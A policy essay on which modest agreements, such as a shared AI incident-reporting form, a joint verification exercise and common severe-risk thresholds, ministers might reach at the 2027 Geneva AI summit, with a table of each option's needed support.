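Switzerland is inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Its own minister, Albert Rösti, wants minimal regulation and hopes to promote the country as a place for research. The delegations are therefore unlikely to arrive with authority to open treaty negotiations. They could settle smaller matters, and a group of willing countries could adopt most of these without everyone else:

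| Possible decision | Whose agreement it needs | Present support |
|---|---|---|
| A small staff to track promises between summits | Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and a few funders | Switzerland's stated wish for stable processes |
| One form for reporting serious AI incidents | Willing governments, which would then require reports from companies | The Norway–Finland call, the Paris Call and Guterres |
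| A joint verification exercise | A host country, a data centre operator and several institutes | The motions accepted by the Swiss government |
| Common thresholds for severe risk | Governments that host frontier developers | The Seoul ministers' unfinished plan and the same Swiss motions |
| A mandate to negotiate a treaty | A large group of states, ideally with the United States and China | Very little; the Swiss government opposed the motion for this |

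The incident form is probably the easiest. Governments could agree on what counts as a serious incident, how soon a company must report one, and which details another country needs to protect itself. The United States and China could use the same form for their own channel without joining anything larger.

A joint exercise would help a future treaty more, because it would produce evidence about what inspectors can detect and how much they learn about the host. Fabiola Gianotti would be well placed to organise one. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that, as the Swiss government's delegate, she is supposed to help launch initiatives that emerge from the summit. She also ran CERN, where scientists from rival countries work on shared equipment.

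Setting thresholds would show whether ministers are willing to be precise, which they failed to be after the Seoul summit. A threshold that left out the United States and China would cover few of the relevant models. But even a provisional threshold, with a date for revising it, would give the next summit's host something to check.

The Geneva summit takes place five months before Guterres's deadline, in the year that Britain chairs the G20. Participants could ask their officials to complete the incident form before the G20 leaders' meeting and report the results at the 2028 summit in the Emirates. They should name the people responsible for each task before they leave Geneva, because nobody was given that responsibility after the Seoul summit.
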